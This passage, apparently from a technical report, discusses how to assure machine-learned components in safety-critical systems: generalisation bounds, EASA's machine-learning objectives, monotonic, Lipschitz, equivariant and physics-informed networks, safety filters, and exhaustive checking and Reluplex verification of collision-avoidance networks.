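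They first trained each network in the usual way, then replaced every weight with a normal distribution centred on its trained value. They used gradient descent to adjust the centres and widths of these distributions to minimise the bound. They centred the prior on the random initial weights, which was legitimate because those weights did not depend on the data. The penalty in the bound then depended only on how far the weights had moved from their initial values.

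The smallest bound on true error was 16.1 per cent, for a randomised network with a training error of 2.8 per cent. For that network, KL(Q‖P) was 5,144, which is about 0.094 when divided by 55,000. The other five bounds were between 17 and 22.3 per cent. When Dziugaite and Roy repeated the procedure with random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound was vacuous.

Dziugaite and Roy's bounds from 55,000 training images were roughly five to seven times as large as the upper limits of around 3 per cent they obtained using 10,000 held-out images. The bounds are also for a network that draws new random weights for every input, so they would not cover the original network, with fixed weights, if a car maker installed it.

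Bounds from description length can apply to a fixed network. Wilson cites one from 2022 that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6 per cent, with at least 95 per cent probability. This is a notable result for a theorem, but it is 1,660 times the pedestrian detector's limit. Researchers have since calculated informative bounds for language models with billions of parameters.

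### The dispute over why large networks generalise

Classical learning theory relies on uniform convergence. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains this as a guarantee that, with high probability, training error is close to true error for every function in a class at once. A class has this property for every data distribution only if its capacity, or ability to fit arbitrary labels, is finite. A smaller capacity gives a stronger guarantee.

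Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in 2019 that this approach can fail even when it counts only the networks that gradient descent returns. They constructed tasks on which trained networks have low true error, but for almost any sample of data, at least one of these networks gets nearly the whole sample wrong. A guarantee that covers all these networks at once must allow for that gap between sample error and true error, so the bound is close to 100 per cent even though each network generalises well. The result shows a limit of one method of proof and gives no reason to expect the networks to fail in use.

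Wilson thinks that bounds that use a prior have long explained the puzzle. On this account, a large network generalises because it has a soft preference for simple functions, which other kinds of model can also have. For example, Wilson's penalised 150th-order polynomial fits structured data sensibly but can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a prior directly on functions, reproduces Zhang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with partly random labels.

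Wilson applies the same explanation to double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model gains parameters. Once a model is large enough to fit all the training data, adding parameters increases the share of parameter settings that give simple functions, so training is more likely to find one. In one study that Wilson cites, researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with a low training loss, and its test accuracy was competitive with that of networks trained in the ordinary way. If Wilson's explanation is right, the optimiser contributes less to average accuracy than many researchers have assumed.

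Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such accounts change the meaning of simplicity. The classical theorems are about simple classes of functions. In the newer accounts, an individual network counts as simple if it has a property such as small weights or a short description. In their view, no theorem connects that property to generalisation, so calling the network simple tacitly assumes a connection that has not been proved.

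The bound for a prior gives simplicity no special role. It holds equally for a code that assigns short descriptions to intricate functions and long ones to simple functions. The bound is small when the network that fits the data has high prior probability. Whether simple functions suit a given task is an empirical question, and Goldblum and colleagues' compression results are part of the evidence. The бound therefore expresses an assumption about the task as a number, but a developer learns only after training whether the assumption was a good one.

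### What the European aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explicitly asks developers for bounds. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (2024) sets out objectives that EASA expects to use when approving learned components. Under objective LM-04, the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", and under LM-14, the applicant should verify those bounds on the test data.

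As an example, EASA gives a classical bound on the gap between training error and error in operation:

gap < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the hypothesis class can label in every possible way. For a modest class with d = 1,000 and a million training examples, the formula limits the gap only to 8.7 percentage points. Reducing that limit to 0.01 points would take about 2.2 trillion examples. Deep networks have far larger VC dimensions. The best known upper limits on the dimensions of Dziugaite and Roy's networks were between 26 million and 187 million.

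EASA acknowledges that the bounds for large models are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". It says that sharper bounds may become possible, and mentions compression as one way to get them. In the meantime, it accepts bounds that applicants obtain during testing. These do not depend on the model's complexity, but they require a large test set in addition to the training set. An applicant with a deep network can therefore meet LM-04 with a held-out test, the zero-bit case in the table above.

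Three other objectives, including LM-02 and LM-07-SL, concern bias and variance in the statistical sense. Under LM-02, the applicant sets acceptable levels for both. Under LM-07-SL, the applicant must consider the trade-off between them when choosing a family of models, and show that training is reproducible. EASA suggests estimating both by retraining on different samples of the data, which would also reveal some of the disagreement between equally accurate networks. It also advises choosing a family complex enough for low bias but not so complex that variance becomes high. Double descent shows that this can be poor advice for deep networks, because a model much more complex than the apparent optimum may generalise better.

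LM-08 calls for evidence that the selected model meets the chosen levels. For this, EASA measures bias as the mean of the training error and variance as the statistical variance of that error. These differ from the textbook quantities, which describe how predictions vary across training sets. The Inception network that memorised random labels made no training errors, so it would score zero on both measures. A separate objective, LM-09, requires an evaluation on test data, which would show that the network does not generalise.

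In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 for consultation. According to EASA (2026), it also covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report that the new issue splits LM-04 into two objectives. S-LM-06 concerns generalisation a priori, before a model is trained, and SU-LM-14 concerns it a posteriori, afterwards. They consider theoretical bounds still too loose to satisfy the a priori objective for large networks. For the a posteriori objective, they propose checking a collision-avoidance network on every point of a finite grid, which needs no statistical bound.

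The division is useful because a calculation before training can help developers decide how much data to collect or how small a model must be, but for a large network, only evidence about the trained model can support a claim close to the limits that aviation requires.

### When a bound is worth calculating

In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) proposed using generalisation bounds in hazard analysis, much as engineers use failure rates for hardware. If a bound was too high, developers would collect more data, including edge cases, and train again. Kaindl and Kramer conceded that the bounds available at the time were orders of magnitude above the measured errors.

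Adding edge cases in that way may improve the detector, but the training set then no longer follows the operational profile, and a bound on the pfd is valid only if it does. Kaindl and Kramer recognise this difficulty. Altered copies of images and successive video frames also break the assumption that examples are independent. With a held-out test, developers can train on any mixture of examples, because only the test demands need to be drawn from the profile.

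A generalisation bound also shares the main limitation of a test, because both concern only the average error on one distribution. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), developers in aviation often assure a neural network only by evaluating it on held-out data, which cannot be sufficient for an assurance case. A bound does not fill that gap, and it can even favour a shortcut. If every volunteer in the training images wears a reflective vest, the rule "report a vest" probably has a shorter description than a rule that recognises people, so its bound would be tighter.

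For a deep network with a strict limit, a bound from the training data adds almost nothing to a good held-out test. Such a bound is more useful for a very small model, such as a fallback rule with five 16-bit thresholds. If that rule fits a million independent demands from the operational profile, its bound is 0.0058 per cent, which is within the pedestrian detector's limit, and the developers need no separate test set. Avoiding a separate test set could matter where demands are expensive to collect, but a failure-free test of a finished rule would need only about 30,000 demands.

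Loose bounds can also help developers choose between models. Kaindl and Kramer cite a study in which ranking networks by a bound gave much the same order as ranking them by measured error, although the bound's values were far too high. Developers could use such a ranking to select candidates, then test the chosen network on fresh data.

The finite-class formula is most useful when developers compare several finished networks on the same test set. Suppose they have 20 candidates and will accept any that passes without a failure. The hypothesis class contains only those 20 networks, so ln|H| is 3.0, and the test needs about 59,900 demands instead of 29,956 to keep the chance of accepting an unsafe one below 5 per cent. With 1,000 candidates, it needs about 99,000. The developers must settle the list before they see any test results. If they retrain a network in response to its failures and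 test it again on the same demands, the new candidate depends on the test data, so the formula no longer applies.

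## Building known structure into the model

Some inductive bias is unavoidable, but developers can choose part of it and justify it from what they know about the task. For example, a learned braking controller should never brake less because an obstacle is closer, and a battery model should conserve electric charge in its predictions. If the architecture enforces such a rule, an engineer can claim that the rule holds for every input, including those no test covers.

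### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint holds for every input and every setting of the parameters, because the architecture cannot compute a function that breaks it. A soft constraint only encourages the training algorithm to find a function that follows the rule. Developers usually add it as a penalty:

loss = error on the data + λ × violation of the rule,

where λ sets the weight of the rule against accuracy. A hard constraint is therefore a restriction bias, and a soft one is a preference. Augmentation is also soft.

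*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) notes that penalizing violations of a rule during training does not guarantee that the network will follow the rule when it is used. The penalty is evaluated only at chosen points, and even there training can leave a small violation if that lowers the error. If the penalty is zero at all those points, the network may still break the rule at other inputs, just as a network with zero training error may still be wrong on new data.

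Developers can still test how well a model satisfies a soft constraint. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) scores models by their average violation over a set of inputs, counting satisfied constraints as zero. A test with no failures can also put an upper bound on how often the model violates the constraint, but only on average across inputs, while a hard constraint supports a claim about each input.

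### Monotonic networks

A network is monotonic if raising any of its inputs never lowers its output. If a braking controller's inputs are the closeness of an obstacle (minus its distance) and the closing speed, and its output is the braking force, monotonicity means that it never brakes less when either input rises. According to *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026), a network is monotonic whenever none of its weights is negative and its activation function never decreases. Raising an input then cannot lower the weighted sum in any unit of the first layer, so it cannot lower that unit's output, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Developers can guarantee non-negative weights by training unconstrained parameters and using their squares as the weights.

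If every input in x lies between the corresponding inputs in a and b, it follows that

N(a) ≤ N(x) ≤ N(b).

One check can therefore cover a whole region. If the controller commands full braking for an obstacle 20 m ahead at a closing speed of 15 m/s, it does so for every nearer obstacle and every higher speed.

The rule can still allow dangerous predictions. A monotonic network that fits the three measured stopping distances must predict between 25 m and 56.25 m at 24 m/s. This range excludes the cubic curves that predicted 10 m or 100 m, but it includes the nearest neighbour's prediction of 25 m, which led the car to hit the obstacle. The design can also exclude good functions. A network with non-negative weights and ReLU units can compute only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. To represent a braking command that rises and then levels off at its maximum, the network needs a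 different activation function or a cap on its output.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) applies monotonicity to a whole control loop. The method trains a monotonic controller together with a monotonic function N that should be low in safe states and high in unsafe ones, and divides the possible states into boxes. N is lowest at a box's lower corner, so checking that corner of an unsafe box is enough to show that N is high throughout the box. For the other boxes, the method follows the system for a few steps from the upper corner and checks that N stays low. These checks cover the whole box if the physical system also preserves order, meaning that a state that starts higher stays higher.

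The training loss is the sum of the shortfalls at the corners. If it reaches exactly zero, a theorem guarantees that the controller can keep the system out of the unsafe states. The built-in monotonicity extends the result from these finitely many points to all inputs. Without it, a loss of zero at the corners would normally prove nothing about other inputs.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

The earlier smoothness calculation assumed that the right answer changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, a property called L-Lipschitz continuity. Developers can impose the same limit on a network and then calculate how far an input must change before the network's answer can change.

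Let M be the margin, which is the highest class score minus the second highest. If the input moves by a distance d, the list of scores moves by at most Ld. The margin shrinks fastest when the top score falls and its rival rises by the same amount, and it then shrinks by √2 × Ld. The answer cannot change while the margin is positive, so it is the same for every alteration smaller than

r = M / (L√2).

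This distance is the certified radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that calculating it takes only one run of the network.

Suppose the pedestrian detector has L = 1, takes pixel values from 0 to 1, and gives "pedestrian" a score of 1.3 and "no pedestrian" a score of 0.8. The margin is 0.5 and the radius is 0.354. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the radius covers a change of about 1.6 brightness levels out of 255 in every value. In a colour image with a million pixels, it covers a change of about a twentieth of a level in every value. Brightening that whole image by one level moves it a distance of 6.8, far outside the radius.

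The network's Lipschitz constant L is at most the product of its layers' constants. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses this product as a bound because calculating the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large networks. The bound can be very loose. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 3,300, so designers usually give every layer a constant of 1.

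Designers can impose known structure on a model softly or exactly. For a layer with weight matrix W, adding the penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss pushes W towards an orthogonal matrix, which preserves distances, but the trained W is only approximately orthogonal. To impose the constraint exactly, the designer can train a free square matrix θ and use the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weights. This matrix is orthogonal for every θ, so the weights stay orthogonal throughout training.

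A large margin is weak evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is known. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on a small photograph, but a change of about 0.07 to the image was enough to remove it. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

The guarantee reduces accuracy. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz-bounded networks with two billion parameters on ImageNet. The version for small alterations was 57.0 per cent accurate, and it was both right and certified to a radius of 0.14 on 41.2 per cent of images. The version for a radius of 1 was 41.0 per cent accurate, and both right and certified on 22.4 per cent of images. By comparison, the ordinary ResNet-50 networks in the underspecification experiment were 75.9 per cent accurate. On CIFAR-10, a larger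 network and computer-generated training images raised accuracy from 85.0 to 92.7 per cent, and the share both right and certified at 0.14 from 73.2 to 81.7 per cent. Transformers are harder to bound because their standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows an answer to be stable, not correct. If the detector takes the pedestrian with the umbrella for a road sign, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on all very similar images. To claim correctness, an engineer also needs a smoothness assumption about the task. If the network's constant is L, the true function's constant is K, and the network is exact on an example at distance d, then

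error ≤ (L + K) × d.

Stopping distance rises by at most K = 3.75 m for each extra metre per second of speed, up to 30 m/s. If the network's output has the same limit and there are measurements at every whole metre per second, the error is at most (3.75 + 3.75) × 0.5 = 3.75 m. K is an assumption about the world, although the physics of braking supports it here.

SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), written by German researchers and companies, criticizes such distances as detached from what specific applications require. The pixel calculation supports this criticism, since rain or dusk changes an image far more than any certified radius allows.

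The software that issues certificates can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues report that other researchers found exploitable flaws in a widely cited certifier. In one demonstration, it certified a model on 98.42 per cent of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although alterations within that radius could change the model's answers. A common way of estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and makes the certified radius too large.

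### Equivariant networks

A network h is equivariant to a transformation g, such as a rotation or a shift, if

h(gx) = g h(x).

If a network is equivariant to translation, moving a pedestrian ten pixels to the right in the image moves the reported position ten pixels to the right. If the output should not change, as with a yes-or-no label, the network h must satisfy h(gx) = h(x) for every input x and transformation g, and it is called invariant.

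Convolutional networks are only approximately equivariant to shifts. For a finite set G of transformations, developers can make any network equivariant by running it on every transformed copy of the input, undoing the transformation on each output, and averaging:

h̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹h(gx).

For quarter turns, the sum has four terms. Turning the input by 90 degrees only reorders these terms and turns each by the same angle, so their average turns with the input.

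If a model has the same rotational symmetry as its task, a correct answer in one orientation guarantees correct answers in every orientation related to it by that symmetry. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) uses symmetry to reduce the training that a controller for a four-rotor drone needs. A drone's motion in still air follows the same laws whichever way it faces, so training while it faces north can also teach it to fly facing east. The designer has to choose the right set of rotations, because turning the drone about a vertical axis leaves the direction of gravity relative to the drone unchanged, but rolling it onto its side does not.

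### Physics-informed models

A physics-informed neural network uses a penalty for breaking the equations that govern a system. Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2025), in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning*, compared this method with building the physics in. Their hybrid model contains the known equations, and a network supplies only the missing part:

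rate of change of x = known physics(x) + network(x).

If the state must satisfy a law g(x) = 0, such as constant energy, projection can enforce the law by moving each predicted state to the nearest state that satisfies it.

One experiment used NASA data from real lithium-ion batteries. The models predicted a battery's voltage during discharge from its current and temperature. The hybrid model contained the electrochemical equations but learned one complicated term in them. The table gives averages over 25 training runs.

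| Model | Use of the physics | Parameters | Average voltage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Built in | 10,078 | 0.038 V |
| Small hybrid | Built in | 68 | 0.100 V |
| Physics-informed network | Penalty | 10,174 | 0.113 V |
| Black-box network | None | 10,120 | 0.146 V |

The comparison somewhat favours the hybrids, because all the models received unscaled data, which handicaps ordinary networks. The larger hybrid took 3.5 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.01 seconds for the physics-informed network.

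In the battery equations, the learned term affects only the voltage, so the charge that leaves one electrode arrives at the other for any network parameters. An engineer can claim this for every input, but not a similar guarantee about the voltage, because nothing limits the size of the learned term.

Further experiments used six simulated systems. On a robot arm, the hybrid with projection had a mean squared error of 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ after training on a tenth of the data, compared with 4.7 × 10⁻³ for the physics-informed network after training on all of it. This is an extreme case, because the built-in equation described the arm completely and left nothing to learn. For a mass on a spring, the built-in part specified only that position changes at the rate given by velocity, so the network had to learn the force. On this system, the physics-informed network was more accurate, and the hybrid got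 worse with more data. The physics-informed network also did better on two of the other systems.

The measured violations are harder to interpret. On the robot arm, the average violation was 3.97 for the physics-informed network and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for a black-box network with projection. Spotorno and colleagues write that projection gave their hybrid equally small violations, but they report 1.95 for the arm. For a rotating rigid body, they report 0.500 with projection and 0.495 without it. Since the hybrid's predictions for the arm were off by only 0.002 on average, they may have measured the violation wrongly; otherwise, the projection did not work. Either possibility is another reason to check a restriction on the finished network.

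The results for penalties are clearer. On the rigid body, adding a penalty to the hybrid raised its average error from 0.024 to 0.090 and hardly reduced the violations. Projection can make training much slower, though. One version took more than 2.7 hours on the mass and spring, while the physics-informed network took about five seconds.

### Output limits and safety filters

Developers can also leave the network unrestricted and correct its output. The simplest correction is a cap, such as a maximum braking command. A safety filter makes the limit depend on the situation. The simplex architecture can work this way. In the version that Rueß and Burton describe, a verified monitor checks each proposed action, and the result of that check, rather than the network's confidence, determines whether the safe controller takes over.

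For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, full braking can serve as the safe controller. The filter accepts the network's command only if the car could still stop before the obstacle after following it for one step. At 20 m/s, the car needs 25 m to stop. Suppose the obstacle is 28 m away, a step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the network commands a constant speed. The filter accepts the first command, which leaves 26 m. The next would leave 24 m, so the filter brakes fully instead, and the car stops 1 m short of the obstacle. During full braking, the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the car stays safe whatever the network outputs.

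This guarantee holds only if the brakes can deliver 8 m/s². If a wet road allows only 5 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 26), or about 12 m/s. The filter also needs the obstacle's distance. If the camera component does not detect a pedestrian, the filter receives no distance and accepts the command to keep going.

More general filters limit how fast a safety margin h, such as the distance to an obstacle, may shrink. The rate of change of h must be at least −α(h), where α(0) = 0. With α(h) = 0.5h, a robot may approach a wall at up to 2 m/s when it is 4 m away, but only 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026) trains α together with the controller instead of fixing it in advance.

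Its first simulated test used a system whose velocity the controller sets directly. The test compared several networks whose last step adjusts the output to meet the constraints against an ordinary network trained with a penalty of 100 times the violation. The ordinary network broke some constraints, and so did HardNet, an earlier design with the adjustment step. Two versions of a newer design, CAffNet, met every constraint used in training and had the lowest average cost.

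*CAffNet* (2026) reports a similar result for learning a function with piecewise limits, repeated with five random seeds. The experiments deliberately used more constraints than the network had outputs, a case in which HardNet can violate some of the constraints. An assurance case therefore has to state the conditions on which a method's guarantee depends. For nonlinear constraints, Goertzen and colleagues' HardNet++ corrects the output in repeated small steps and can meet the constraints to any chosen tolerance, though only under certain regularity conditions.

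### When a built-in assumption is false

A false hard constraint causes errors that more data cannot correct. Suppose developers make the pedestrian detector invariant to shifts, but its task is to report whether a person is in the car's path. Shifting an image can move a person from the road to the pavement, yet the network must give both images the same answer. If one person in ten is in the path and the images are otherwise alike, the network is most accurate when it always answers "not in the path", which is right 90 per cent of the time but misses every person in the path. An equivariant network avoids this problem because the position it reports moves with the person.

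*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) gives the general limit for a classifier. Group each input with all its transformed versions, and let p be the share of a group that has the group's most common label. An invariant classifier can give only one answer per group, so at best it is right on that share. If c_p is the probability that an input belongs to a group with share p, then

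accuracy ≤ Σ c_p × p.

In one experiment, the symmetry held for a quarter of the inputs. The rest formed groups of inputs related by the symmetry, and each group was split evenly between two labels. A model with the symmetry built in must give every input in a group the same label, so its accuracy could be at most 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5 per cent.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) extends such limits to continuous transformations and to cases where the versions of an input are not equally likely. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) reviews the corresponding result for numerical predictions, where the error is at least as large as the spread of the right answers within each group. A detector allowed only one error in 10,000 inputs cannot meet that requirement if the symmetry is false for even a few inputs in 10,000.

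Building in physical laws carries the same risk. Spotorno and colleagues note that networks designed to conserve energy cannot represent friction without extensions. They also warn that forcing predictions to satisfy a wrong law can do more harm than using slightly wrong equations of motion. Data can overcome a soft constraint that is false, so a developer who is unsure of a rule may prefer to impose it as a penalty, but then cannot claim that the network always follows the rule.

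### What constraints leave out

Most of what a pedestrian detector has to learn cannot be written as a constraint, for the same reason that nobody can fully specify the task. The constraints that can be written mostly concern position and movement. For example, at ten images a second, a person running at 15 km/h moves about 0.4 m between images, so if the reported position jumps by 3 m, at least one of the two reports is wrong. This check cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every image.

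In *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning*, Condurache, who works at the car supplier Bosch, sees a more basic conflict between safety engineering and learning. Safety engineers ask how severe and how probable a failure is, how people could react to it, and what causes it. A learned model relies on correlations, so it is hard to find a causal explanation for a wrong answer. Condurache argues that prior knowledge introduces some causality. Developers can use known invariances to narrow the hypothesis class, and a monitor can check whether the model's decisions obey physical laws.

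For perception, building in known structure does little to help trace a failure to its cause. If a monotonic controller brakes too late, an investigator can at least rule out that it braked less because the obstacle was closer. If a shift-equivariant detector misses the pedestrian with the umbrella, the investigator can rule out only the person's position in the image. Condurache accepts that little can be done to make learned models comprehensible, and considers good data even more important for safety than design.

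It is also hard to tell whether an ordinary network has learned a known rule by itself. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, attributes this to the lack of internal variables with a clear meaning. For a network that locates an aircraft on a runway, Valentin proposes training separate internal values to represent the aircraft's sideways offset and heading. A developer can then test whether each value predicts only its own quantity. This makes the network easier to examine, but it provides test evidence rather than a guarantee.

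SafeTRANS lists the "certified integration of prior knowledge" among its open research challenges. Researchers can already build particular equations into a network. The open challenge is to guarantee that the whole system follows the known dynamics when part of the physics is unknown. The battery model shows that this is partly possible, because a designer can guarantee a law that the learned term does not affect, such as the balance of charge. But where the learned term enters the equation, it can cancel the known physics unless something else limits it.

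SafeTRANS describes the related problem of using the structure of a task to generalise from one example to infinitely many. A person who finds a vehicle uncontrollable at one speed knows that it will also be uncontrollable at higher speeds and with a heavier load. A monotonic network can generalise in the same way if speed and mass are among its inputs. A camera image contains only pixel values, so another component, usually a learned one, must first estimate such quantities.

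## Checking every input: exhaustive tests and formal proof

An assurance argument can leave out inductive bias completely when engineers have checked every input the component can receive. They can do this if the number of inputs is finite and they know the right answer for each. How the network generalises then makes no difference, because no inputs are left unchecked.

There are far too many possible camera images to check them all. Checking every black-and-white image of just ten by ten pixels would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ years at 20 microseconds per image. But some learned components take only a few numbers as input, and the best-studied example is aircraft collision avoidance.

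### A network that replaces a table

ACAS X is a family of systems that detect a possible collision between two aircraft and advise a manoeuvre. Its designers modelled how the aircraft move, calculated a score for every possible advisory in each of many situations, and stored the scores in a lookup table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score. According to Christensen and colleagues, the table would need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has about 512 MB. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less space.

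This use of machine learning is unusual because the designers had already calculated the right answers, and the network only has to copy them. The table of those answers therefore completely specifies the network's task.

Parts of ACAS X were not public, so *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presented two simplified versions that anyone can use. HCAS advises left and right turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents.

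### How a Safety Net works

A Safety Net combines a network with a small store of the network's known errors. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), built one for HCAS and one for VCAS in these steps:

1. Train a network on every grid point, meaning every combination of values listed in the table. The developers hold nothing back for testing, because they want the network to memorise the table.
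2. Run the trained network on every grid point and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Store each mismatch together with the right advisory.
4. In flight, round the sensor readings to the nearest grid point and look for it in the store. If it is there, issue the stored advisory. Otherwise, use the network's.

At each grid point, either the network agrees with the table or the point is in the store, so the combined system gives the table's advisory at every grid point.

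| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Mismatches in the store, all networks | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

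Both systems would fit in current aircraft computers, but the comparison with 4 GiB exaggerates the saving because that figure is for ACAS X itself, and these grids are much smaller. HCAS, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Simply listing the right advisories, at one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than that system's Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS system to about 20 MiB, and they warn that none of their sizes represent a production system.

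Exhaustive checking should be practical even for large grids. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid covering the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion points for each horizontal subsystem. HCAS takes about 20 microseconds per input on an ordinary processor, so one processor could check them all in about seven hours. A larger network would take longer, but developers could split the work among many processors.

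### What inductive bias still changes

Christensen and colleagues trained networks with three activation functions: ReLU, LeakyReLU (which lets through a small fraction of each negative value) and GELU (a smooth alternative). The ReLU networks typically left the fewest mismatches. Christensen and colleagues suggest that ReLU suits the table because the right advisory changes abruptly from one region to the next, but they did not test this explanation separately.

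The training target also mattered. Small VCAS networks trained only to pick the best advisory had, by the median, at most a tenth as many mismatches as networks trained to reproduce every score. How the network receives angles probably mattered too. Bearings of −180° and 180° are the same direction, but an ordinary network receives them as the two most distant numbers in the range. Christensen and colleagues suggest using the sine and cosine of each angle instead.

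These choices are part of the inductive bias, but they affect only the size of the store. If a network got half of the table wrong, the store would have to hold that half, and the system would still give the right advisory at every grid point. The DLR team can therefore report a generalisation gap of exactly zero to the aviation regulator, but only for the grid.

The argument still depends on the aircraft's computer producing the same outputs as the one that ran the check, since a tiny difference in arithmetic can change the advisory when two scores are nearly equal. It also depends on the table being right, because the Safety Net reproduces any bad advice in it. Julian and Kochenderfer checked the safety of the resulting flight paths separately, using reachability analysis to calculate every state that the aircraft could get into. They verified that both of their simplified systems were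 safe.

### Between the grid points

Real distances and angles rarely fall exactly on the grid, so the rounding in step 4 determines the advisory in nearly every encounter. HCAS lists bearings 9° apart, so rounding can change a bearing by up to 4.5°. For an aircraft 5,000 feet away, that shifts its position sideways by about 390 feet. At the longest ranges, neighbouring grid points are 8,000 feet apart.

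The original table-based systems interpolate the scores instead of rounding the inputs, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose these are the scores at two neighbouring grid points, and the highest score wins.

| Advisory | Point A | Point B | Interpolated halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left turn | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Weak left turn | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| No turn needed | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Near the midpoint between A and B, rounding gives a strong left turn on A's side and no turn on B's side, while interpolation gives a weak left turn on both sides. A Safety Net would match the table perfectly at A and B and still differ from the original system between them.

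Rounding is the nearest-neighbour rule that gave a stopping distance of 25 m for a car at 24 m/s, when the true distance was 36 m. The argument therefore relies on an inductive assumption again, that the advisory at the nearest grid point is safe for all the situations around it. But this assumption is about the task and the grid, so engineers can examine it without knowing anything about the network. There is some evidence for it, since *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) cites simulations in which the table gave effective advice when the system used the nearest entry.

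Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, described an earlier Safety Net that covered the continuous space between grid points. They divided the space into boxes with grid points at their corners. For each box, they tried to prove that the network could give only advisories that the table gave at one or more of the corners. Boxes for which the proof failed went into the store. In 87 per cent of the boxes, the table gave the same advisory at every corner, so the proof could succeed only if the network gave that advisory throughout the box.

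This is a stronger result than a check of the grid points, but it took much more computing. A fast verification tool settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower, exact tools took 48 to 63 hours to settle the rest. These times are for 304,000 boxes, with the speeds of both aircraft fixed. Variable speeds would increase the number of boxes 121 times, to about 36.8 million, which would take eight to ten months at the same rate. The rule for the boxes also involves a judgement about the task. In the example above, it would accept a strong left turn or no turn anywhere between A and B, but reject the weak left turn that interpolation gives.

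Built-in structure can sometimes cover the gaps between tested inputs with less work. Suppose a learned braking controller must command full braking whenever the distance to an obstacle is no more than the stopping distance, which is v²/16 metres at a speed of v m/s. A grid with steps of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s, up to 100 m and 30 m/s, has 301,301 points. If the controller is monotonic and commands full braking at one point, it also does so at every shorter distance and higher speed. If the engineer also requires it to brake slightly early, by about half a metre at 30 m/s, testing the grid points covers all the values between them.

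### How Reluplex proves a property

One of the exact tools that Damour and colleagues used was Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed and tested on 45 prototype collision-avoidance networks. An engineer gives the tool a range for each input and a requirement for the output. The tool searches those ranges for a combination of inputs that violates the requirement. If it shows that there is none, the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many combinations in the ranges.

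The difficulty comes from the ReLU units. A unit is active if it passes on a positive number and inactive if it replaces a negative number with zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, which standard methods can solve quickly. But each of the 45 networks has 300 units, and therefore 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of states.

Reluplex avoids most case splits. It starts with values that may break the rule for some ReLU units and repairs those units one at a time. If the same unit needs repair five times, the tool splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. It also keeps calculating limits on each unit's input. If the limits show that the input must be positive, for example, the unit must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that after splits on about 10 per cent of the units, these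 limits were often enough to determine whether each remaining unit was active or inactive.

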